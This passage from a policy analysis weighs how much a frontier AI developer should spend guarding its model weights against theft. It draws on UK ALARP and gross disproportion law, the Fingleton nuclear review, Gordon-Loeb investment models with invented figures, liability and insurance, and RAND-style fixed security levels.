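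Applying even the first column so strictly faces a serious objection. HSE can forbid cost arguments against good practice because somebody has already considered the costs. Nobody appears to have done this collectively for model weights. RAND chose its SL3 controls to be feasible, but a measure can be feasible within twelve months and still cost more than it is worth. Until developers, independent security specialists and people who speak for the public have argued over the list, as happens with HSE's guidance, the 262 controls are better treated as a strong presumption than as a minimum requirement. A developer leaving one out would have to explain why, and cost could be part of the explanation.

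### When an industry sets its own baseline

A baseline drawn from common practice could approve a young industry's bad habits, such as letting too many people read the weights. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry "may not necessarily be good practice". A high standard at a few companies also does not become the legal standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. Under these rules, neither the laxest common practice nor Anthropic's strictest control would automatically set the baseline. But both rules depend on a regulator with the knowledge to judge, and no such regulator exists for model weights.

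The baseline can also drift upward. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, John Fingleton, who led the taskforce on nuclear regulation, argued that this has happened in Britain's nuclear industry (Fingleton, 2025). He described how the latest plant design can become the standard for the next one, so that regulators and companies expect more each time with no clear link to any increase in risk. In a related example, the industry was already doing better than ONR's numerical targets for radiation doses required. The regulator tightened those targets in 2006 because average doses had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

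Fingleton's clearest case concerns the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. It puts the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, which is normal for reactors of this type. According to Fingleton, some ONR inspectors objected and cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as relevant good practice, although Sizewell B is a fundamentally different design. They suggested dual lifting systems, ramps or major changes to the building. One ramp needed a structure 230 metres long, which would in effect have meant redesigning the whole site. He judged these alternatives grossly disproportionate and thought some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after significant delay and expense.

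Fingleton is a critic, and the inspectors may have had better reasons than this account includes. Even by this account, the rule itself worked, because Hitachi-GE could depart from Sizewell B's practice if it justified doing so, and eventually it did. The inspectors' apparent mistake was to treat a practice that suited one reactor as relevant to another. *Ways of Working* (2025), which the UK government agreed with nuclear regulators and companies, accepts good practice as sufficient proof on its own, but only where it is "genuinely relevant" to the circumstances.

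But the right to depart from good practice is worth less if using it takes more effort than complying. Fingleton found that dutyholders often add precautions because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. The same reactor was fitted with expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, however, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection.

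A list of 262 controls could easily become the kind of checklist Fingleton complains about. An AI developer might adopt all of them to avoid an argument, including some that make little sense for the way its researchers work. Fingleton wants dutyholders, rather than regulators, to identify which good practice applies, and to look for it in other dangerous industries too. That would suit a mature industry with a regulator strong enough to challenge its choices. In AI, it would leave developers to decide what counts as adequate protection for everyone else, roughly as they do now.

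The complaint about rising standards is also weaker for AI than for nuclear power. A standard can justifiably rise even when the risk doesn't, since HSE accepts that good practice may change when a precaution becomes cheaper or technology improves. Better interfaces could let researchers work without holding a copy of the weights, which would make reasonable a limit that was once too disruptive. The risk is probably rising too, because Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences and a more capable model is more dangerous if stolen. A regulator could still guard against unjustified additions to the baseline by requiring each one to be supported by a greater danger, a cheaper or less disruptive control, or better evidence that the control works, and not just by another company's use of it.

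## The case for weighing costs without a bias toward safety

Fingleton's complaint about rising standards was part of a broader criticism of the gross disproportion test. In his November 2025 review, he recommended that Britain stop judging precautions by whether their cost is grossly disproportionate and judge them only by whether they are proportionate.

The economic argument for weighing costs without a bias toward safety is that HSE's value of preventing a fatality, about £1.3 million, already reflects what people would pay for safety. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company may have to spend £13 million to prevent one expected death. The same money could prevent ten deaths if a hospital or a road authority could prevent each one for £1.3 million. A company that refuses a precaution doesn't usually give the savings to a hospital, but somebody still pays for the precaution. In the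 nuclear industry, according to Fingleton, those who pay include electricity consumers and taxpayers. If £1.3 million undervalues safety, HSE could openly raise the figure, which would be easier to debate than a multiplier that HSE has never fixed.

### An unsettled legal rule

The test's legal basis is also weak, because judges have described it both with and without the word "gross". The Supreme Court considered the question again in 2011, in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. Knitting workers had sued over hearing loss from years of noise at 85 to 90 decibels, just below the threshold for action in the official guidance of the time. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The employers won by three judges to two.

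The judge Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss". He thought the employer only had to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable, with no extra weight given to safety.

Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding, but he doesn't give their reasons. The ordinary rules of precedent suggest one reason to think it isn't. A judge's statement of the law binds lower courts only if the decision depended on it, and the decision in *Baker* arguably depended instead on whether a factory that met the accepted noise standards of its day was unsafe at all. If it was safe, the court had no need to define "reasonably practicable". The case also arose under an older statute than the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which HSE enforces, although both use the same key phrase.

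Fingleton adds that the concept "is not used internationally" and that the UK is an outlier. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, for example, refers only to "proportionate" decisions. His claim is too broad for safety law in general, since Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 requires dutyholders to consider whether a cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Even in radiation protection, the UK may be less of an outlier than he claims, because the commission wants doses kept "as low as reasonably achievable", and ONR considers that principle broadly equivalent to ALARP.

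### Large costs for small gains

Much of Fingleton's evidence concerns the nuclear industry's spending on very small risks. ONR has a benchmark of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that anyone outside a site receives from its normal operation. Below that level, ONR considers further scrutiny a poor use of its time. The benchmark comes from dividing HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of death, 1 in a million a year, by an assumed 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR's inspectors are supposed to use the benchmark as a guide, but according to Fingleton, companies and regulators treat it as a target.

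Fingleton's ventilation example is the air filters that the designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor added to the exhausts of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area during the British assessment. If he means the legal dose limit for the public, which is 1 millisievert a year, the filters cut a neighbour's annual dose by one ten-thousandth of that limit, or 0.0001 millisieverts. On the standard assumption about radiation risk, that lowers the neighbour's chance of a fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure.

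He does not give the price of the filters, so we can't calculate the ratio of cost to benefit, but we can estimate the most that HSE's method would have required the company to spend. If 10,000 neighbours each received the full reduction every year for 60 years, which is a generous assumption, the benefit would be worth about £8,000 using HSE's doubled value for cancer deaths. Even at a factor of 10, the company could have refused to spend more than about £80,000, and filters for two parts of a nuclear plant probably cost more than that. The example is therefore good evidence that the industry overspends, but it does little to show that the disproportion factor is the reason.

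Some of the review's most striking figures are for measures that came from environmental and planning rules, not from the test. For example, the developer of Hinkley Point C spent £700 million on fish protection that, by its own modelling, would save 0.083 salmon a year, along with several hundred other fish, mostly shad.

The free-market Adam Smith Institute goes further than the review in *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?*, calling for Britain to scrap ALARP. It points to about 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C and similar reactors in France and Finland that cost 27% and 53% less. It argues that a regulator takes the blame for an accident but does not pay for a delay, so it keeps asking for more safety measures. That incentive is real, but it would remain under any wording of the test, and the institute does not show how many of the 7,000 changes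 came from ALARP.

### Six considerations instead of a ratio

In place of gross disproportion, Fingleton proposed regulations under which six considerations would determine whether a measure is proportionate:

1. the nature of the hazard;
2. how likely it is to occur;
3. how much harm it could do, and to how many people who might foreseeably be affected;
4. the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
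5. any relevant policy guidance from the responsible minister or the regulator;
6. whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, either completely, to some extent or in a particular form.

This is not quite the same as a factor of 1, because the list does not assign weights to its items. A court could still demand extra precautions against a catastrophic hazard by relying on the first and third considerations. Ministers could also bring back a bias toward safety through their guidance.

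The sixth and last consideration is the largest departure from HSE's formula, in which the cost is what the dutyholder sacrifices. If a precaution delays a power station, the public also goes without low-carbon electricity, and the decision-maker would have to consider that loss. This consideration could also help an AI developer, because an air-gapped cluster might prevent or slow some research, and nearly any limit on access to weights changes how somebody works. However, Fingleton took the value of nuclear power as given because the government had already committed to building more. Unless a minister or regulator had made a similar judgement about frontier AI research, a developer would be vouching for the value of its own work.

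### What the government promised and what followed

The UK government responded on 13 March 2026 in *Building our nuclear nation*. It accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, although Minhinick noted in a law firm's briefing of the same name that the government would not carry out all of them exactly as proposed.

The recommendation on gross disproportion illustrates the difference. Fingleton wanted to replace the test, whereas the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers could more easily tell what it means in practice. The government would consult by summer 2026 and intended to finalise any changes before the end of the year. A definition could keep a strong bias toward safety, and even set the factor at 10. It would need careful drafting, since the government's own summary of the case law reverses the comparison, describing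 a benefit grossly disproportionate to the cost.

The government also said that any option would maintain the current level of protection for workers and the public, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament repeated the commitment. This leaves limited room for a lower factor, because protection would fall if companies could then drop precautions that prevent real harm. A lower factor could safely remove precautions that achieve almost nothing, but a correct calculation would seldom require those at any of the usual factors.

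Two related promises had earlier deadlines. An independent expert panel was to report by June 2026 on how the nuclear industry should interpret HSE's tolerability regions, without changing the legal dose limits. Government, industry and regulators were also to sign and publish a shared Proportionality Action Plan by the summer.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public panel report, Action Plan, consultation on "gross disproportion" or draft regulations, though one of them could have appeared without much notice. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. With no consultation under way, the government is unlikely to finalise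 a definition by the end of the year. Its deadline for the whole programme is still the end of 2027, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026).

Other parts of the programme have progressed. In May the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) found very little information about its contents. The barristers thought the bill might have to amend the 1974 Act, or create a power to clarify it, because of the conflicting cases. They also warned that replacing the test could affect every high-hazard industry under that Act. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR opened a consultation in July on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety and expects to publish the final version in December.

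### Is the factor to blame?

People who work with the test tend to blame how the industry uses it. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes a nuclear sector that pursues zero risk and pushes ALARP "to its limit", beyond what HSE has ever asked for. The ONR plans reported in World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) consist of clearer guidance, better coordination between regulators and more flexible assessment of new designs, and do not include a lower disproportion factor.

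Staffing is another explanation. Prospect, a union that represents professional staff at nuclear companies and their regulators, complained in *Time to stop talking and start acting* that the government wants regulators to support growth but does not let them pay enough to attract and keep skilled people. Fingleton found a similar shortage in the industry, where companies without enough expertise rely too heavily on the regulator's guidance. White & Case's *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK* (2026) doubts that legislation would achieve much unless individual teams at the regulators became less cautious. Their point is that changing the factor would not solve the problem, and none of them argues directly for a factor of 10 or any other number.

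Some of the Fingleton review's findings weaken its own case against the disproportion factor. According to Fingleton, the factor in nuclear practice is 10 for a plant that only just meets ONR's basic safety level, and 1 for a plant that reaches the level at which ONR usually stops looking for improvements. So for the smallest risks, where his complaint about negligible gains is strongest, the test already weighs costs and benefits equally. He also found that most ALARP assessments use qualitative arguments and that companies make little use of cost-benefit analysis, so there is often no calculation for the factor to distort.

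Reformers can reasonably reply that the word "gross" may encourage overspending precisely because nobody does the calculation. An engineer who knows only that the cost must be grossly disproportionate has little reason to argue against another filter. But defining the term clearly and using figures more routinely would address that problem without reducing the factor to 1.

The defenders also argue that the bias protects people who have no say. A plain balance already counts those people's losses in full, so the argument needs a further reason to favor safety. That reason could be moral, because a loss imposed on someone who never agreed to the risk may be worse than an equal expense for the company that created it. Or it could be the practical worry about self-serving estimates.

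The factor can guard against a low estimate of a control's benefits. Suppose a control would cost the invented developer $300 million a year and halve its 10% chance of theft, a benefit worth $600 million a year, including $500 million to outsiders. If the developer estimates the benefits at a third of their true value, the control appears to be worth only $200 million a year, and the developer can refuse it under a plain balance. With a factor of 3 on the benefit to outsiders, the limit on required spending is about $530 million, so the developer still has to adopt the control. But the same factor can also require wasteful spending. If the control cost $1 billion a year and the developer honestly estimated its benefits at $600 million, the limit would be $1.6 billion, and the developer would have to spend $400 million a year more than the control was worth.

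A government that wants more reactors has an interest in how the law defines the test. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) raised the possibility that the reforms could make regulators less independent. An AI regulator under pressure to help its national industry could face the same problem, and a disproportion factor set by statute would be harder to relax quietly than one left to the regulator's discretion.

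### Borrowing a contested factor

In the British test, a factor of 10, or even 3, is a policy choice rather than settled law, and Britain is reconsidering it. Anyone who applies the test to model weights should state which factor they used, explain why, and check whether a factor of 1 would change the answer.

The British review is also a limited guide to what that factor should be. Fingleton excluded nuclear security from his review, and his best examples concern tiny risks that remain after decades of safety improvements. The hypothetical developer's 10% yearly chance of theft is a large risk, and most of the loss would fall on outsiders. Fingleton's argument would apply better to the last few restrictions at a company that had already made theft very unlikely.

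The dispute makes no difference to controls that cost less than they are worth, because a plain balance requires those too.

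## What economic models say a developer should spend

A plain balance of cost and benefit counts everyone's losses, but a company deciding for itself has a financial reason to count only its own. Economists have worked out how much such a company would spend on security. The usual starting point is Gordon and Loeb's model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, extends it to attacks that come in clusters.

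### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model covers one firm, one set of information and one period, such as a year. It starts with the probability *t* that somebody attacks, the loss *λ* to the firm if the attack succeeds, and the vulnerability *v*, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security. Gordon and Loeb multiply *t* by *λ* and call the result *L*, so the firm's expected loss is *vL*.

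Suppose the invented developer has a 50% chance each year of facing a serious theft attempt, and an attempt has a 20% chance of success (*v*). The yearly chance of theft is then 10%. A theft would cost the developer $2bn, so *L*, which is that cost multiplied by the chance of an attempt, is $1bn, and the expected loss *vL* is $200m a year.

The firm chooses *z*, the amount it spends on extra security. The breach function *S(z, v)* gives the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers this probability, but that each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The firm's gain is the reduction in its expected loss, minus what it spent:

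**net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

To find the best *z*, differentiate the net benefit with respect to *z* and set the result to zero. The term *vL* does not depend on *z* and drops out, which leaves:

**−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1**

The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar of spending would prevent, and the right side is that dollar. Because returns diminish, each dollar saves the firm more than a dollar until the two sides are equal, and less after that.

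Suppose the developer could buy many small security measures, and spending $32m on them would halve its 10% chance of theft. Spending $64m would cut the chance to a third of its original level, $96m to a quarter, and so on. The developer does best by spending $48m, which lowers the chance to 4% and prevents $120m of expected loss. Beyond that point, each extra dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

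### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb solved the model for two families of breach function, in which *α* and *β* measure how productive security spending is:

**S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β** and **S = v^(αz + 1)**

In both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. For the invented developer, that limit is about $74m a year on top of its existing security. In the first family, the highest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when *β* is 1 and approaches 1/e as *β* grows. The example above uses this family with *β* = 1, and its $48m is 24% of the expected loss. In the second family, the share is ln(x)/x, where x = −αvL ln(v), and it peaks at 1/e when x = e.

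In the second family, very vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that the firm does best by spending nothing on it. In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical examples, the firm spends nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. HSE, by contrast, demands more as the risk rises.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit held for every breach function that met their assumptions, and it does not. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson credited the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who had dropped the assumption of steadily diminishing returns. In one of Hausken's cases, early spending has little effect and later spending has much more.

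Willemson then broke the limit without dropping that assumption. He considered a threat that the firm can remove completely by spending an amount *b*:

**S = v × (1 − z/b)^k**, for spending up to *b*

When *k* is just above 2, the best level of spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. A small change to the end of the curve makes it meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. Relaxing one technical condition about the curve's smoothness allows *k* to be close to 1, and the best level can then approach 100%. In that case the last dollars are almost as productive as the first, so the firm has little reason to stop before the threat is gone. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article that Gordon and Loeb co-wrote, states the 37% result for the original two families.

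Nobody knows which curve describes an AI developer. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* points out that the evidence is thin even for ordinary companies. An earlier study of email viruses at Japanese firms favoured the second of Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves, but it compared only those two.

The three controls also fit the model imperfectly. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can buy security in small increments with no fixed cost, but a partial air gap protects very little. They also held the chance of an attack constant, although they noted that restricting employees' access could lower it if each employee with access counts as a threat.

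A more serious problem is that their attackers don't respond to what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a defender may do best by spending as much as the entire potential loss. For the invented developer, that would be $2bn instead of $74m. This extreme case could arise if poorly defended targets attract more attacks. A firm without good security may then be almost certain to suffer a breach, so its expected loss is nearly the full loss. The $74m is therefore a rough guide to what the developer would spend for its own benefit, and could be much too low.

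### Why the developer turns down a two-person rule

Suppose a two-person rule would cost the invented developer $50m a year, mostly in researchers' time, and would cut the annual chance of theft from 10% to 8%. The developer would save 2% of $2bn, or $40m a year. That is $10m less than the rule costs, so the developer would decline it.

The rule could save less than it costs even though the $50m is below the $74m limit, because the limit applies to the developer's total extra spending rather than to any particular control.

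The answer changes when the calculation includes losses to outsiders. If a theft would cost them an expected $10bn, the rule reduces their expected loss by $200m a year, on top of the $40m it saves the developer. The rule costs $50m and prevents $240m of expected loss, so it passes even at a disproportion factor of 1.

Economists call a loss that falls on people outside a decision an *externality*. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities may lead companies to spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society, and that this can be rational for them. The invented developer, for example, has estimated the risk correctly but still makes a choice that leaves society as a whole $190m a year worse off.

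Stolen weights could cause large losses of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could damage a developer's business and its country's technological lead. A thief would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer would bear the damage to its own business, but most of the other harm would fall on people with no connection to the company.

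Gordon and Loeb acknowledged in 2002 that their model left out externalities. In 2015, they and two co-authors added these to the model and found that counting outsiders' losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of what outsiders can expect to lose. In the invented developer's case, outsiders can expect to lose $1bn a year, so the increase could be up to $368m. That is five times the limit on what the developer would spend for its own benefit, but the $368m figure depends on the same assumptions about the breach function.

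### Two gaps between the firm and the ALARP answer

The amount that is best for the developer to spend differs from the amount ALARP requires because the two count different people's losses and differ in how far a measure's cost must exceed its benefit before the developer may refuse it. The table shows these two effects separately. As before, the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefit to outsiders. The last two columns use the earlier example of many small measures, where the first $32m of spending halves the chance of theft.

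| Test | Most the developer must pay for a control that cuts the 10% chance by a fifth | Total yearly spending on small measures | Remaining yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own optimum | $40m | $48m | 4% |
| Plain balance (factor of 1) | $240m | $164m | 1.6% |
| Factor of 3 | $640m | $288m | 1% |
| Factor of 10 | $2,040m | $539m | 0.6% |

*All figures are invented.*

Only the first gap matters for the two-person rule. The developer ignores harm to outsiders and so refuses the rule. Once that harm is counted, no choice of factor changes the answer. The factor would matter for an equally effective control that cost more than $240m a year.

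Which gap is larger depends on the disproportion factor and on how one measures the gap. Counting outsiders multiplies the limit for a single control by six. A disproportion factor has a larger proportional effect only if it is above 7. For the small measures, a factor of 10 adds more dollars than counting outsiders does, but prevents less theft. Counting outsiders lowers the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 1.6%, and the factor of 10 then lowers it to 0.6%.

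In this example, most of the protection comes from making the developer count other people's losses. The factor multiplies only the benefit to outsiders, so if a regulator let the developer leave outsiders out of the calculation, the limit for the control in the table would be $40m whether the factor was 3, 10 or any other number.

### Does a factor above 1 waste money?

The economic objection to HSE's factor applies to model weights too. In the table, moving from a plain balance to a factor of 10 costs another $375m a year but prevents only about $129m of expected loss, including the developer's own, so the extra spending exceeds the benefit counted in the calculation by about $246m.

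Money spent to satisfy a gross disproportion test might prevent more harm elsewhere, perhaps within the same company. Suppose a regulator applies a factor of 10 to the theft of weights and a factor of 1 to the misuse of models through ordinary accounts. The last dollar spent on preventing theft might prevent 10 cents of harm, while a dollar spent on detecting misuse would prevent a dollar's worth. Moving money from preventing theft to detecting misuse would make the public safer at no extra cost. The regulator can't be sure that a developer would move the money, but the two kinds of work compete for some of the same engineers.

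Uncertainty in the estimates does not by itself justify a disproportion factor. Suppose a theft has a 90% chance of costing outsiders $1bn and a 10% chance of costing them $91bn. The average is $10bn, which already includes the rare disaster. An analyst who used the most likely figure, $1bn, would understate the expected harm by a factor of ten, and a disproportion factor of 10 would correct the mistake. The case for a factor is therefore strongest when analysts work from typical outcomes, and much weaker when they have made an honest attempt to include the worst ones.

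Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about average results. They thought this was reasonable for most security decisions but unrealistic for a catastrophic loss, which people would pay more than the average loss to avoid, so they did not intend the model for catastrophes or for the protection of national assets. They also noted that the best level of spending rises as the decision-maker becomes more averse to risk. If the theft of a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, comparing the cost of controls with the average loss they prevent would undervalue the controls that prevent the theft.

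The harm from stolen weights is also irreversible. A developer that adopts an unnecessary two-person rule can drop it after a year, having lost at most $50m, but it can never recall stolen weights. When better evidence is likely to arrive soon, this is a good reason to adopt a control first and reconsider it later. This argument is weaker for a control that would delay research, because a company may not be able to regain a lead lost to a rival.

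Risk aversion and irreversibility justify some bias toward security, but neither implies a factor of 10. A regulator could instead use a factor of 1 and openly place a higher value on preventing catastrophic harm, much as HSE could raise the value it places on preventing a death. Using both the higher value and a large factor would need a separate justification.

### Liability and insurance

A government could also let the developer choose its controls and make it pay for the harm a theft causes. If the developer had to compensate outsiders in full, the two-person rule would save it $240m a year, and it would adopt the rule without a regulator requiring it. Without liability, the rule falls only $10m short of paying for itself, so the developer would adopt it even if it expected to pay just over 5% of outsiders' losses.

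Having to pay full compensation would make a developer count other people's losses as well as its own, but the developer would still only weigh the cost of a control against the harm avoided, as under a plain balance. A court would have to award more than the harm done to reproduce a disproportion factor of 3 or 10.

The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever theft causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence law, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court would still have to decide whether reasonable care included a two-person rule. A regulator applying the gross disproportion test would face much the same question.

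In practice, outsiders might recover very little. They would have to discover that a theft had happened and prove that a particular attack or fraud used the stolen model. If the thief were a foreign intelligence service, it would be unlikely to disclose either fact. Anthropic already listed claims over harm its models cause as a business risk in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also warned that states might gain access to its proprietary data, and that people might get jobs there under false identities to do so.

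A very large loss could also exceed what the developer can pay. Anthropic has about $131bn on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could afford a $10bn judgment. But an expected loss of $10bn could come from a 1% chance of a $1tn disaster. If the invented developer were worth $100bn, it could lose no more than that, so its expected payment after a theft would be $1bn instead of $10bn. It would still adopt the two-person rule, which would now save it $60m a year, but it would refuse an equally effective control that cost $100m, even though that control would prevent $240m of expected loss. Liability therefore works worst for catastrophes, which are the main reason to worry about stolen weights.

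*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, for other reasons, that liability is a poor fit for frontier AI. People tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a company caused harm with Manus, a Chinese AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would be the easiest target, whether or not it was to blame. The paper also argues that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by much more than a month.

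The complaint about blame is less convincing for theft, because the developer decides how well to guard its weights and may be the only responsible party that a court can reach. The complaint about unpredictability is stronger, because a developer deciding today whether to isolate a cluster cannot know how a court will judge that decision after a disaster.

Insurance could turn a rare and uncertain court judgment into a yearly premium. A policy covering all of the outsiders' losses would cost the invented developer at least $1bn a year, since the insurer would pay out that much on average. If the insurer priced the policy by risk, the two-person rule would cut the premium by $200m at the next renewal. But a company has little reason to insure against losses it will never have to pay, so insurance works only alongside liability or a legal duty to buy cover.

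The insurer would also have to check how secure the developer was, for instance by confirming that the second person reads each request before approving it. Without such checks, careful and careless developers would pay the same premium, and an insured developer might have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there have been too few thefts of frontier weights for a useful record.

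*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 paper from the Bank of Canada, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients. Clients cannot see how much a firm spends on security, and the firms spend too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this equally well by shifting losses from clients to firms or by setting a minimum level of security spending. The people a stolen AI model might harm are in a weaker position than those clients because many are not customers of the developer and so cannot take their business elsewhere. If they also cannot recover their losses in court, a minimum requirement is the more practical remedy, but the regulator must then work out how much security to require.

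## The case for fixed requirements regardless of cost

A regulator can also set a minimum level of security without weighing the cost of each control. It decides how much damage a stolen model could do and which attackers the developer must be able to stop, then requires whatever controls are needed to stop them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher come close to this view in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which urges the U.S. government to treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Governments already treat the security of plutonium as a national security responsibility.

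### Starting from the danger and the attacker

International guidance sorts nuclear material by type and quantity. Two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium is Category I material, which needs the strictest protection even if nobody has ever tried to rob the site. The state then describes the attackers that the operator must defend against. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline of this "design basis threat" and keeps the details secret. For the theft of weapons-usable material, the outline includes well-trained armed groups, help from an insider and cyber attacks. The operator has some choice about how to defend its site, but it cannot argue that such a group is unlikely to pick it.

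The state defines the threat partly because it has the relevant intelligence. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who rates OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, similarly thinks AI companies would benefit from seeing classified threat assessments, according to the Free Press Journal.

AI developers have adopted part of this approach. Many define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, covered the policies of twelve companies. Eleven dealt with the security of model weights, and nine defined capability thresholds. The table gives examples from the survey and from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

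| Developer | Trigger | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks or manipulation | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | The model can replace any of its teams of AI researchers | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| Microsoft | "High" risk | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
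| Meta | "Critical" risk | Access for a few experts, and protection as far as is "commercially practicable" |
| Anthropic | The model can stand in for scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons | Company plan: at least its current ASL-3. Advice to the industry: roughly SL4 |

Under these policies, unlike the nuclear rules, each company chooses what triggers its requirements and which attackers to defend against. Even Meta's highest standard includes a cost limit, and Meta decides what is commercially practicable.

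RAND's security levels supply the list of controls. RAND scored how feasible each attack was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and placed measures against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for all but the top two grades of attacker, so the defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. RAND did not formally consider cost in this sorting. It later adjusted the lists in discussion with its experts, and did not intend them as a compliance regime.

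### Why weighing one control at a time can fail

Unlike a fire, a thief can switch to whichever route is still open, so each control can look worthless when assessed on its own. Suppose a state can steal the invented developer's weights either by hacking in or by bribing an employee, and would switch to the other route if one were closed. Closing only one route would leave the yearly chance of theft at 10%. The benefit would be zero, so the developer need not spend anything on it, even at a disproportion factor of 10. Closing both routes would cut the chance to 2% and prevent $960m of expected loss a year. If each route cost $200m a year to close, closing both would easily pass a plain balance of cost against benefit, but a developer that assessed the two controls separately would reject both.

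The example is a good argument against weighing controls separately, but not against weighing them at all. HSE already expects dutyholders to consider combinations of measures, and a developer could weigh the pair together. But someone has to know which controls belong together, and a bundle such as SL3 is one attempt to work that out in advance.

A harder problem for the gross disproportion test is that breach frequencies are not available. HSE can say that a type of plant explodes once in 100,000 years because engineers have records of how valves and vessels fail. Nobody has such records for states stealing model weights. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on detected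 attacks would therefore be too low, by an unknown amount.

Uncertainty about the chance of theft can easily matter more than the choice of disproportion factor. For a control that halves the chance of theft, at a factor of 10, the invented developer might have to spend up to $5.1bn a year if the chance is 10%, but only $51m if it is 0.1%. That is a hundredfold difference, while raising the factor from 1 to 10 multiplies the limit by less than nine. A regulator that sets a fixed level doesn't need to estimate how often states will try to steal the weights. It needs to know whether a team with a given level of skill could get in, and it can hire such a team to find out.

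But choosing a security level still involves some judgement about likelihood. RAND's feasibility scores are rough estimates of the chance that one operation succeeds, and a regulator that requires SL4 but not SL5 has decided that a top-priority operation by a leading state is too unlikely, or too hard to stop, to plan for. This estimate is cruder than the one a gross disproportion test needs, and the regulator makes it once for everybody.

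A developer can never recover stolen weights, so the timing of controls matters. A developer that reviews its controls every year can add an approval rule within weeks, but RAND thought some SL5 measures might take years because they involve rebuilding data centres or developing new hardware. If the developer waits until its estimate of the risk justifies the cost, the protection may arrive after the theft. A capability threshold can avoid this if the developer starts building when it expects to reach the threshold. A cost-benefit analysis could do the same by counting the expected danger of future models, though a company under commercial pressure has a reason to leave that out.

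### The trouble with self-assessment

A developer that does its own calculation chooses every input, so it can get the answer it wants without lying. Suppose it puts the chance of theft, the harm from a theft and the effectiveness of a control each 30% too low, and the cost of the control 30% too high. None of these errors is large enough for an inspector to call dishonest, but together they make the ratio of cost to benefit almost four times as high. A control with a true ratio of 3 then appears to have a ratio of more than 11, and the developer can refuse it even under a test that requires controls costing up to 10 times their benefit.

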